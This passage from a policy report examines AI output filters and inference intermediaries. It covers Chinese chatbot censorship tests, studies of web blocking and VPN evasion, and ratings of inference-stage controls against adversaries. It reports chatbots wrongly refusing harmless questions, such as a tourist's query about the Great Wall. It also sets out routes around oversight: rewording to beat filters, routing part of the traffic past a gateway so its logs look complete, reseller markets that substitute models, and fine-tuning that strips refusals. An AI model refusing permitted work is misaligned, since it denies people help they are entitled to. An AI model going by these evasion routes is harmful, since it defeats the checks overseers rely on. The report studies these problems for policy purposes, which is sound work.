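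The library sizes were already only recommendations in TC260-003, but the refusal rates were requirements. The national standard keeps all these figures but gives companies more room to argue about them. It also drops the rule about third-party models, a rule that had alarmed Chinese companies building on foreign open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

To test refusals, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. With samples of exactly 300, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender, age and health, so a model that refused every question about politics would fail. The standard therefore limits overblocking, the blocking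 of harmless material, as well as underblocking.

Companies can easily meet the limit on overblocking because each writes its own test questions and can choose easy ones. Bit Wise reports that companies could hire an outside agency to run the tests but almost always run them themselves, and that the tests do not involve trying to trick the model. Passing also reveals little about how often a service wrongly refuses ordinary users' questions, since a bank of 500 questions about sensitive subjects does not resemble what people ask in a normal day.

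Provincial regulators may demand more than the published standard. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says they often do, and advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase has a commercial interest in making compliance sound hard. Still, any extra demand for refusals pushes companies to block more, and Bit Wise mentions no matching demand for fewer mistaken refusals.

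The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a model can pass even if one in ten of its answers to the test questions contains a listed risk. Companies need a filter as well as a well-trained model because the Measures require them to stop illegal content whenever they find it.

For models that run on a user's own phone, the Standardization Administration of China requires a safety module on the device. The module checks answers against a keyword library, which must update itself regularly over the internet, and keeps safety logs that it can either upload when the phone is online or export locally. Three on-device phone services were among those that completed their filing in September and October 2026. Zittrain expected regulators to turn to software on users' own devices, and China has begun to do so for AI, at least where a company supplies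 the model.

### Before, during and after the answer

Every service on the register has its own filter, and outsiders cannot inspect the keyword lists. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a computer security conference in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues worked out from the outside where the filters act in five popular chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance), Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba). They and three experts on Chinese censorship wrote 80 questions likely to trigger it, each in English, simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed each of the resulting 240 questions into each chatbot five times, at a human pace and in a new conversation each time.

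The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service, because on screen a refusal that the model learned in training looks much like a message from a separate filter. They could often tell the two apart in the traffic, since several services sent an explicit error code when a filter intervened. They counted only filters outside the model.

These filters can act at three points. An input block stops the question before the model begins to answer. Some services search the web before answering, and a search block ends the exchange at that stage, whether or not the results have arrived. An output block interrupts the answer after the model has started to write, and usually replaces the text with an error message or a suggestion to change the subject.

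A correct answer to "Who is the leader of China?" can trigger an output block. Qwen's model correctly answered in English that the leader was Xi Jinping, and the answer reached the researchers' computer, but the screen then showed a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its answer to the same question in at least four of the five runs in every language. Kimi blocked the question at the input stage when it was written in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones. The question isn't subversive, so the trigger was probably Xi's name, which a correct answer can hardly avoid.

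| Service | Questions blocked in at least one run, out of 240 | Share | Where most blocks fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78% | Output |
| Kimi | 117 | 49% | Output |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37% | Output |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Input |
| Doubao | 14 | 6% | Input |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, although all five companies work under the same Measures. These counts leave out cases where a model has been trained to decline or to repeat the official line, so the gap does not show that Doubao answers freely. In one of five runs, Qwen described the removal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, while in the other four it mentioned the reports of an extramarital affair. The questions were also chosen to be provocative, so the shares do not show how often ordinary users are blocked.

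If the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Baidu-Chat rarely blocked questions at input and did most of its blocking after the model had begun to answer. The other four services all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese, and also a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same set of questions in simplified and traditional characters but a largely different set in English, and Qwen's input filter blocked more questions in English than in Chinese.

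Output filters were inconsistent. Of 349 cases in which one stopped an answer, only 29 recurred in all five runs, because a language model words its answer differently each time and the filter reacts to the wording. A user who asked again would often have got a reply. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, but only 504 of 1,200 attempts (42%).

Late blocking also lets forbidden text through. The answers that filters cut off on DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so most of the forbidden text had already reached the user's computer, and sometimes it appeared briefly on the screen. A service could avoid this by checking each whole answer before sending it, but the user would then wait longer for the first word. The researchers eventually got past the filters on every question the services had blocked by rewording their questions.

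The study describes the services at one point in time, and all five had changed since January 2025. The researchers tested the public websites and named no test location in mainland China. A smaller round of tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same pattern of blocking, so the results probably do not depend on one network, but a user in Beijing might see different results.

### Refusals in general

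Pan and Xu asked more broadly whether models from China withhold more than models from elsewhere. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put these to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. Most of the models dated from 2023, and the newest from early 2025. They used the models' APIs rather than consumer apps, and counted any failure to answer, whether it came from a filter or from training.

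BaiChuan refused 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Users also lost information through false answers, which are harder to notice than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

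By its own account, the study "does not establish a causal linkage" between the regulations and the refusals. Chinese models might refuse more because of the data they learned from, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet, or because their makers had less money and computing power. In the study, English questions produced fewer refusals than Chinese ones, as the data explanation predicts, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also came much closer to the American ones on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters that Baidu's censored search engine does cover, where a generally weaker model should have struggled too.

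The timing of the models' releases is weak evidence that the Measures increased refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain its openness. Chinese internet companies had also censored search and social media for years before 2023, so some of them would probably have filtered their chatbots without a new law. Ablove and colleagues' traffic records are more direct evidence of how the chatbots block content, because training data alone would not produce an error code reading "content filter". Neither study can separate the effect of the 2023 Measures from that of the older censorship rules on which they build.

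Pan and Xu also found that DeepSeek refused a request with no obvious political content. They had asked for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall popular with tourists. They suspect the cause was nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong.

### What a licence can and cannot enforce

Because it can withhold licences, the Chinese state has got filters into more than a thousand services without operating any of them. The filters block answers on political subjects, but which answers they block depends on the company, the language and sometimes chance. Licensing doesn't reach foreign providers that never apply, but Article 20 of the Measures lets the CAC call on other agencies to take "technical measures" against them. In practice that means blocking them with the Great Firewall, China's national web filter. The government had begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023,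 months before the Measures existed.

The mandate also encourages companies to refuse too much. A company can lose the right to operate if its chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square, but refusing a tourist's harmless question causes only brief annoyance. The standard's only counterweight is a 5% limit on mistaken refusals, which applies to questions the company writes itself. A Western law with different targets but similar penalties would give companies the same incentive.

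How well the filters worked would depend partly on what they targeted. TC260-003 also asked providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people, copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The national standard has no such passage, and its list of 31 risks includes nothing equivalent. Chinese filters mostly look for subjects, such as Tiananmen Square, that are forbidden whoever asks about them. Neither study tested whether a filter could judge questions like the one about the sedative, where the danger depends on who is asking.

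## How well does national web filtering stop people reaching what it blocks?

If a country required an inference intermediary, a model provider abroad could ignore the requirement. The main way left to enforce it would be to make the country's internet access providers block that provider, much as China blocks foreign sites with the Great Firewall. Economists and political scientists have measured how well such barriers work for pirated films, pornography, foreign news and social media.

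### How access providers block a site

To open a website, a phone first asks a domain name server, usually one run by the access provider, for the site's numerical network address. It then connects to that address and normally gives the site's name in readable form in the opening message of the encrypted connection, because one machine may host thousands of sites. The access provider can intervene at the lookup, at the connection to the address, or when the phone sends the site's name.

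| Method | What the access provider does | How users or sites get round it |
|---|---|---|
| By domain name | Its name server refuses to give the address, or gives a false one | The user chooses another company's name server, or the site adopts a new name |
| By network address | It discards all traffic to that address | The site moves to a new address, while unrelated sites at the old one stay unreachable |
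| By site name | Its equipment reads the name in the opening message and cuts the connection | The browser and the site encrypt the opening message as well |

Blocking by domain name only requires the access provider to edit a list, while blocking by site name requires equipment that inspects every connection. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round these methods. The user's device opens an encrypted connection to the VPN company's server, usually in another country, and that server fetches the site. The access provider sees only traffic going to the VPN, so a government that wants to stop this has to block the VPNs too, or make them unpleasant to use.

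### One piracy site, then nineteen, then fifty-three

In 2012 British courts ordered six access providers, with 98% of the market between them, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The courts added 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The providers stopped looking up the sites' names, but the films stayed online. As Danaher, Smith and Telang explain in *Website Blocking Revisited*, many in the entertainment industry expected blocking to push viewers towards legal services, while critics expected pirates to move to other sites.

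*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found that the critics were right about the first round of blocks and the industry was right about the other two. Nearly everyone in the country lost access at the same time, so the study had no unblocked group for comparison. It instead compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites. Someone who had visited The Pirate Bay every evening lost far more than someone who had never visited it, so if the blocks changed behaviour, the heaviest users should have changed most. This method assumes that heavy and light users would have followed similar trends without the blocks.

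After the Pirate Bay block, its users moved to other piracy sites and to VPN sites, and did not use legal services more. After the 2013 and 2014 rounds of blocking, piracy fell and the affected users' visits to paid legal streaming sites rose by 7% to 12%. The share of pirates who gave up could be quite different from that increase.

The researchers attribute the contrast to the effort of switching sites. Someone who loses one trusted piracy site probably already knows another, but someone who loses nineteen has to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk a virus, so a subscription may look easier.

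### Two experiences of the Great Firewall

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang followed well over a thousand university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017 and gave some of them, chosen at random, a free tool for getting past the firewall. To encourage some of these students to use it, they offered them four months of quizzes, paying $2.50 for each quiz whose answers required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

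Chen and Yang found that the students who had free access but no encouragement spent "virtually no time" on foreign news sites. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points, or 25%, more likely to activate the tool, which implies that only a little over half of the others did. After the payments stopped, the encouraged students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than those given only access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep the connection.

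The firewall had therefore been holding back very little demand, at least for news. The students' indifference is stronger evidence of this because students at Beijing universities are probably more curious about foreign news than most Chinese internet users. Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to defeat censorship have to consider demand for information as well as supply.

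Demand for ways around the filter was much stronger when the government blocked something people already used. Instagram was openly available in China until the government blocked it on 29 September 2014. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) estimate that 53% of the app's active users there, between 8 and 16 million people, kept using it through VPNs and similar tools. By comparison, about 0.026% of Chinese internet users had been on Twitter, which was already blocked.

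When China blocked Instagram, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads there in a single day. Twitter sign-ups rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, because a VPN that reaches Instagram also reaches every other blocked site. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect. Still, nearly half of Instagram's active users in China stopped using it, even though they could easily have downloaded a VPN.

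Instagram's users already had a daily habit, whereas Chen and Yang's students had never formed the habit of reading foreign news. Chatbots are also a habit for many people now. Eight in ten children in the United Kingdom use them, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a survey release from the communications regulator Ofcom. China blocked ChatGPT early, when few people there depended on it. A country that cut off access to a popular chatbot today, as happened briefly with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, would be closer to the Instagram case. The gateway effect could then make matters worse, because anyone who installed a VPN to keep using a familiar chatbot could also reach services with no safeguards.

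### Age checks in the United States

Since January 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Internet access providers are not involved. In most of these states, Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking every visitor whose network address placed them in the state. Other large sites ignored the law. A VPN gets past this kind of block, as it does a national filter, because the site receives the VPN server's address instead of the visitor's.

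Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to study age-verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mixture of states that didn't and whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. They registered this plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many alternative assumptions. In the journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), they estimate that three months after a law passed, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that ignored the law had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

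Searches show the direction of the change but are a poor guide to its size, because each percentage has a different starting point and a search for "VPN" doesn't show what the person did next. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) has better data, from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who let the measurement company Comscore record their browsing. Comscore knows where each device is registered and records its visits whether or not a VPN is running. The paper compares devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

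Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites, about 50 were on sites that did nothing to comply with the law, and that use continued as before. Another 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, presumably by VPN. Ten moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and the other ten disappeared. Total time fell by 15% or less in every group of users that Brown and colleagues examined.

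The researchers could not see VPN use directly, so they inferred the VPN figure from the minutes that people in closed states still spent on Pornhub and similar sites. They considered whether people were just looking at the closure notice, but those visits should have dwindled as users learned about the law, and the time spent on the sites did not dwindle.

The panel has larger gaps. It includes no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and does not record browsing in private windows. About 87% of its devices are desktop computers, while Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from phones. The indirect evidence about minors is contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, but use fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households.

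### Age checks in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act has required user-generated pornography sites to check ages since 25 July 2025, and Ofcom can fine those that don't. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites have fallen by roughly a third. Pornhub, the largest site, told the BBC that its UK visitors had fallen by 77%.

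Some of the missing third are probably still watching, since Ofcom's traffic data leaves out people who turned on a VPN before they began to browse. VPN apps had about 2.2 million daily users in the UK by the spring of 2026, up from 1.2 million before the checks began. Ofcom's earlier figures, as reported by The Independent, showed VPN use peaking at over 1.4 million in August 2025 and falling to around 900,000 by November. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier, and the new series shows a lasting increase. Neither series records what people use the VPNs for.

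Ofcom also used monitoring software to track the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a given month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds, which is consistent with children meeting an age check and leaving. Five children had visited such sites both in this study and in an earlier one, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but five children are too few to generalise from, and four of them visited more sites in total the second time.

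One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub before age checks began and went to 25 different sites afterwards. Another switched between Google and 15 pornography sites for 25 minutes, until he stayed on a page that did not ask his age. Of the sites the children visited, 47% had no age checks. Children rarely needed a VPN to reach pornography. Only 5% of those aged 11 to 17 said they had used one to access something meant for older people, though Ofcom warns that children may not admit it.

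### Russia raises the price of evasion

Russia has gone further than any of these countries in fighting VPNs as well as websites. After it restricted the two largest foreign messaging apps, WhatsApp's audience fell by 43% and Telegram's by 49%, according to *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026), published in June on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. Russians were also spending less time online overall because of restrictions on mobile connections, so the blocks may not account for the whole drop.

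Many of those who stayed routinely evade the blocks. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to talk to friends on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website refuses VPN users, and picks up a second phone to read messages from clients. In August, Antipov's *VPN как коммунальный платёж* ("VPN as a utility bill") described people who keep several VPN services at once and share them with relatives. The research firm MAR Consult found that only 10% would give up their VPNs, according to CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026). Stated intentions are weak evidence, but these match the habits that reporters describe.

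The Russian government has responded with a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering in its budget for the next three years, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), and the digital ministry wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. People across the country protested against the Telegram block, according to InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля, але не через війну* (2026). The authorities searched and arrested the organisers, but also postponed an earlier version of the VPN charge until the autumn.

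### Which AI risks would a block reduce?

Small obstacles change what casual users do, but determined users get past them. This holds in every country studied here, although the size of each group varies widely. Roberts told CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, that internet users are mostly impatient, so making some information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read. None of these studies concerned AI, but the distinction between casual and determined users helps to sort AI's risks.

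Casual users account for harms that depend on easy access to a chatbot. A lonely child may come to rely on a companion app, a teenager may ask about self-harm on a bad night, and a schoolboy may fake a nude picture of a classmate because it takes ten seconds. Because many people each contribute a little to these harms, a block that turned away a third of them would do some good, even if the rest found another way.

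Determined users cause the harms that worry governments most, such as hacking by foreign states, organised fraud and attempts to make biological or chemical weapons. The price of a VPN, $4.50 a month in Chen and Yang's experiment, is small compared with their other costs. There are few such groups, but a single success can be disastrous, so a filter that stopped nine in ten of them could still fail at its main purpose.

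Either group could ask the sedative question. Someone who asks about a fatal dose in a moment of rage may drop the idea if the chatbot won't load, but someone who has planned a killing for a month will try another service. Determined people also need little technical skill, as Moscow's interior designer demonstrates, and a sudden block can make people determined even if they only want their usual homework helper back. A government would then find it harder to pick out the dangerous VPN users among millions of harmless ones.

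### Would blocking many sites at once work better?

The British piracy results suggest that a block fails when it is too narrow, and that a government could fix this by blocking every unapproved AI service on the same day. A comparison of age checks on pornography sites in Britain and the American states gives this some support. Ofcom has secured checks on the ten most popular sites, while the second and third largest tube sites in the American study ignored the states' laws. Use fell by about a third in Britain and about a tenth in America. Part of that gap is due to measurement, because the American data included VPN users and much of the British data did not.

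Blocking more sites may bring limited gains, however. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) followed more than 50,000 British internet users and found that blocking 53 sites in 2014 had a smaller effect than blocking 19 in 2013. People who had already lost one set of sites may have become better at finding others. Closing a single site can sometimes have an effect too. In 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, the country's largest piracy site. *From Bootleg to Binge* reports that its users' visits to other piracy sites rose by 20%, but their visits to Netflix also rose by 6%.

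It is also unclear how long the effects last. *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, an article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, mentions a study of the German piracy site Kino.to in which the effects soon faded. A later Italian study of more than two dozen sites also found that the effects faded, which counts against the view that blocking more sites solves the problem. Danaher told TorrentFreak that following people for longer is hard because panels lose members quickly.

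Maintaining a long list takes continual work. Ofcom estimates in its study of children's browsing that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. It has opened investigations covering 88 of them, and 73% of those have since added age checks or blocked British users. In June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites had age checks, up from 41 the previous August. But the number has been falling since January, because sites without checks have gained visitors and entered the top 100.

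The largest difference between piracy and AI misuse is whether a legal service offers what people want. Legal services sold the films pirates wanted, so a little inconvenience could persuade them to switch. An approved chatbot would likewise suit the pharmacy's customers and nearly everyone else who asks ordinary questions. It would be useless to someone who wants an answer it refuses to give, and that person would keep searching however many services the government blocked.

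How many other places a user can find a blocked model depends on whether its weights are public. Danaher and colleagues distinguish between closing a site that stores films and blocking one that only links to them. When the American authorities shut down Megaupload, which held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, links across the internet stopped working and sales of major films rose. A model that one company keeps on its own servers resembles Megaupload, because if the company cuts a customer off, no other site can offer the same model without its help. An open-weight model resembles the films linked from The Pirate Bay, because blocking one host leaves the model available from every other host and from every computer that already holds a copy.

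## How could users and deployers avoid an inference intermediary?

The surest way to avoid an inference intermediary is to run an open-weight model on your own machines, because no outside company then handles the request. Users and deployers can also run such a model on rented machines, buy inference from a provider abroad, or use someone else's account. A deployer that wants to look compliant can send only part of its traffic through the intermediary.

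### What does an open-weight model give up?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points. A 2024 estimate, quoted in *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap considerably by 2025 and stayed roughly as far behind since.

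Open-weight models may lag a little further behind closed ones in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months.

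If those figures hold, a perfect filter on every closed model would keep a given hacking ability from determined people for about half a year. Software makers could use that time to repair flaws, but the delay ends when someone publishes comparable weights. CFG stresses that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards easily and cheaply. It therefore wants the safety decision made before release, which is earlier than any intermediary could act. The half-year delay doesn't apply to the sedative question, because the answer is ordinary pharmacology that a model years behind could supply.

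Running the best open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much equipment, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company, which could identify them but not read their prompts. Some smaller models need far less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, fits on one H100 and scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ansari also describes networks that split a single request among computers with different owners, so there is no single rental company to question.

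It is hard to say how much of the world's AI use already runs on open-weight models, because nobody collects usage data from private copies. Download counts are only a rough guide, since they don't show how much anyone used a model afterwards. In July 2025, CFG found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

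Many businesses will choose open-weight models without intending to evade regulation. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that a typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest cost about 90% less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made closed models commercially successful. A mandate that made closed models slower or more expensive would give businesses another reason to switch.

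### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT was a direct test of what people do when a government suddenly closes an AI service. The country's data protection authority imposed the block on 1 April, citing privacy, and lifted it in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the public activity of more than 36,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They measured how activity changed between the Monday to Thursday before the block and the Monday to Thursday after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain.

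Overall, the Italians' output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers, those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their code. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' output held steady, but they resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported. The researchers suggest that novices may have been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers or been distracted by the chatbot. The evidence that novices' output rose weakens after correcting for the many outcomes tested, but the rise in accepted code survives the correction.

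An earlier version of this paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more dramatic result, that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. That figure came from a smaller sample of about 8,000 people and measured only software releases. The chance that a programmer published a release on a given day fell by about half from a base of 2.4%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

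*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same block and found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. It notes that Italians who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The three estimates disagree on whether output even fell, so they can't support a firm claim about the economic cost. They are also out of date, because programmers in 2023 lost a chatbot that often got code wrong but could still use GitHub's AI assistant. A block on every AI coding tool today would take away much more.

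Both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of Italy's ChatGPT block report the same evidence on circumvention. On the first working day after the block, the share of Italian Google searches concerning VPNs rose by 52 points on an index that runs to 100. The rise faded over the next three days, which is consistent with people finding what they were looking for. Use of bridges, the unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% over the week, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so they could not say how many people regained access to ChatGPT. They note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, which probably confined much of this activity to private devices.

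### When the barrier lasts

In early 2025, Italy's regulator ordered restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. Both measures applied only to DeepSeek's own service. The company had already published the model's weights, so they remained available for anyone to run.

Researchers have learned more from long-standing barriers. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. China also blocks ChatGPT. A market has grown up to help customers in China get past both the providers' restrictions and the state's filter.

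Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes sellers who advertise openly on shopping and messaging sites, take payment in yuan, and forward each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. In one Beijing office building, six of about thirty tenants are in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Estimates of the market's size are rough. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives both that figure and a count of more than 10,800 servers, and the two numbers may measure different things.

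Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured part of this trade in published research. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 that had released code. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a "shadow API", an unofficial service that resells access without saying how it obtains it. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Most of these papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where official access is restricted. AI researchers are an unusual group, so these figures show that resale is common among skilled users but don't measure how common it is among everyone else.

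Customer checks cover only the account holder, so a reseller can open an account and sell access to people the intermediary never checks. A high volume of varied requests doesn't prove resale, since the pharmacy's chatbot also sends many strangers' questions under one account. The intermediary could require every deployer to pass on its users' identities, but that would burden the pharmacy's customers, and a dishonest reseller could invent names.

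The resellers are hard to identify. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared. Eleven used open-source gateway software, the same type of program a mandated intermediary would use.

Buyers also risk getting a different model from the one advertised. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, using a method that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and 11 did not match the advertised model. The method is probabilistic, so a mismatch is evidence of substitution but not proof. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The reseller can also read every prompt. A strict mandate could therefore move some users' private questions from a company with a published privacy policy to an anonymous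 individual, while giving them a worse model.

### Sending only part of the traffic

A deployer could send some of its traffic through the intermediary and the rest around it. A pharmacy, for example, could route its public chatbot through the required gateway and connect an internal tool directly to another provider. The gateway's logs would look complete because they would hold everything the gateway had received. No one can yet say how many deployers would do this.

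How easily a deployer can avoid a filter depends heavily on who controls the connection. Ansari compared output filters at four large vendors. Anthropic applies its filter on its own servers, so every request to them goes through it. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that protects a deployer only if the deployer's software calls it separately. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for several categories of harm. A law that simply required "output filtering" could accept any of these, although a careless or dishonest deployer could easily weaken some of them.

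Google's cloud already works as a filtering intermediary in one respect. When customers use Anthropic's models there, Google checks the images they submit for child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. Images must pass Google's check to reach the model, but customers could avoid that check by buying access to the same model directly from Anthropic.

A regulator could look for missing traffic by comparing the intermediary's metadata log with the providers' bills. If a provider charged a pharmacy for ten million words and the intermediary recorded six million, the pharmacy would have to explain the other four million. This would work with providers that hand over their records, but it would not detect use of a foreign provider that refused to, or of a model running on the pharmacy's own computers.

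### Which controls hold against whom?

Ansari examined these problems across twenty possible controls at the inference stage. Six monitor use, for example by counting each customer's requests. Seven verify claims, such as which model produced an answer, and seven enforce limits, such as output filters, usage caps and off-switches. Ansari judged whether each was ready by looking for working products in the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Fifteen of the controls already rest on commercial technology, two need another two or three years of integration, two still need research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

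Ansari then rated each control against twelve types of adversary as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The adversaries combine four roles with three levels of capability, the highest of which is a state. The roles are the developer who trains a model, the deployer, the end user, and the fine-tuner, who gives a finished model further training.

| Adversary's capability | Controls adequate against an end user | Controls adequate against a deployer |
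|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (a state) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Output filtering is adequate in two of the twelve cases, the low-capability user and the low-capability deployer. It is partially adequate in five and inadequate in five. Companies developed most of these controls to handle misbehaving customers, which is why the ratings are better for end users than for deployers.

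Ansari rates 17 controls inadequate against a state acting as deployer, mostly because the state can run the model on its own infrastructure, where the platform's filters, logs and quotas do not apply. The other three, rated partial, are hardware proof of what code is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's calls to outside tools, and rate limiting. Ansari reasons that rate limiting helps because even a state must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That rating looks generous, since a state running an open-weight model on its own chips need not use anyone's platform, and an intelligence service may not want commercial scale.

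These ratings are one person's judgements, not measured success rates. A second rater checked the readiness scores for seven of the twenty controls, agreed on five and differed by one step on two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With so few items, one changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the table of adversaries, so the count of two in twelve rests on Ansari's ratings alone. The study also searched vendor documents by keyword instead of reading them in full, and it treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage without rating them separately.

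A second expert might well change several ratings by one step. The finding about states would probably still hold, because it follows from where the model runs.

### Why a filter outside the model can survive fine-tuning

Training sets a model's parameters so that it is likely to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a poison. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, so it can remove the refusals. It can even do so by accident, according to research that CFG cites.

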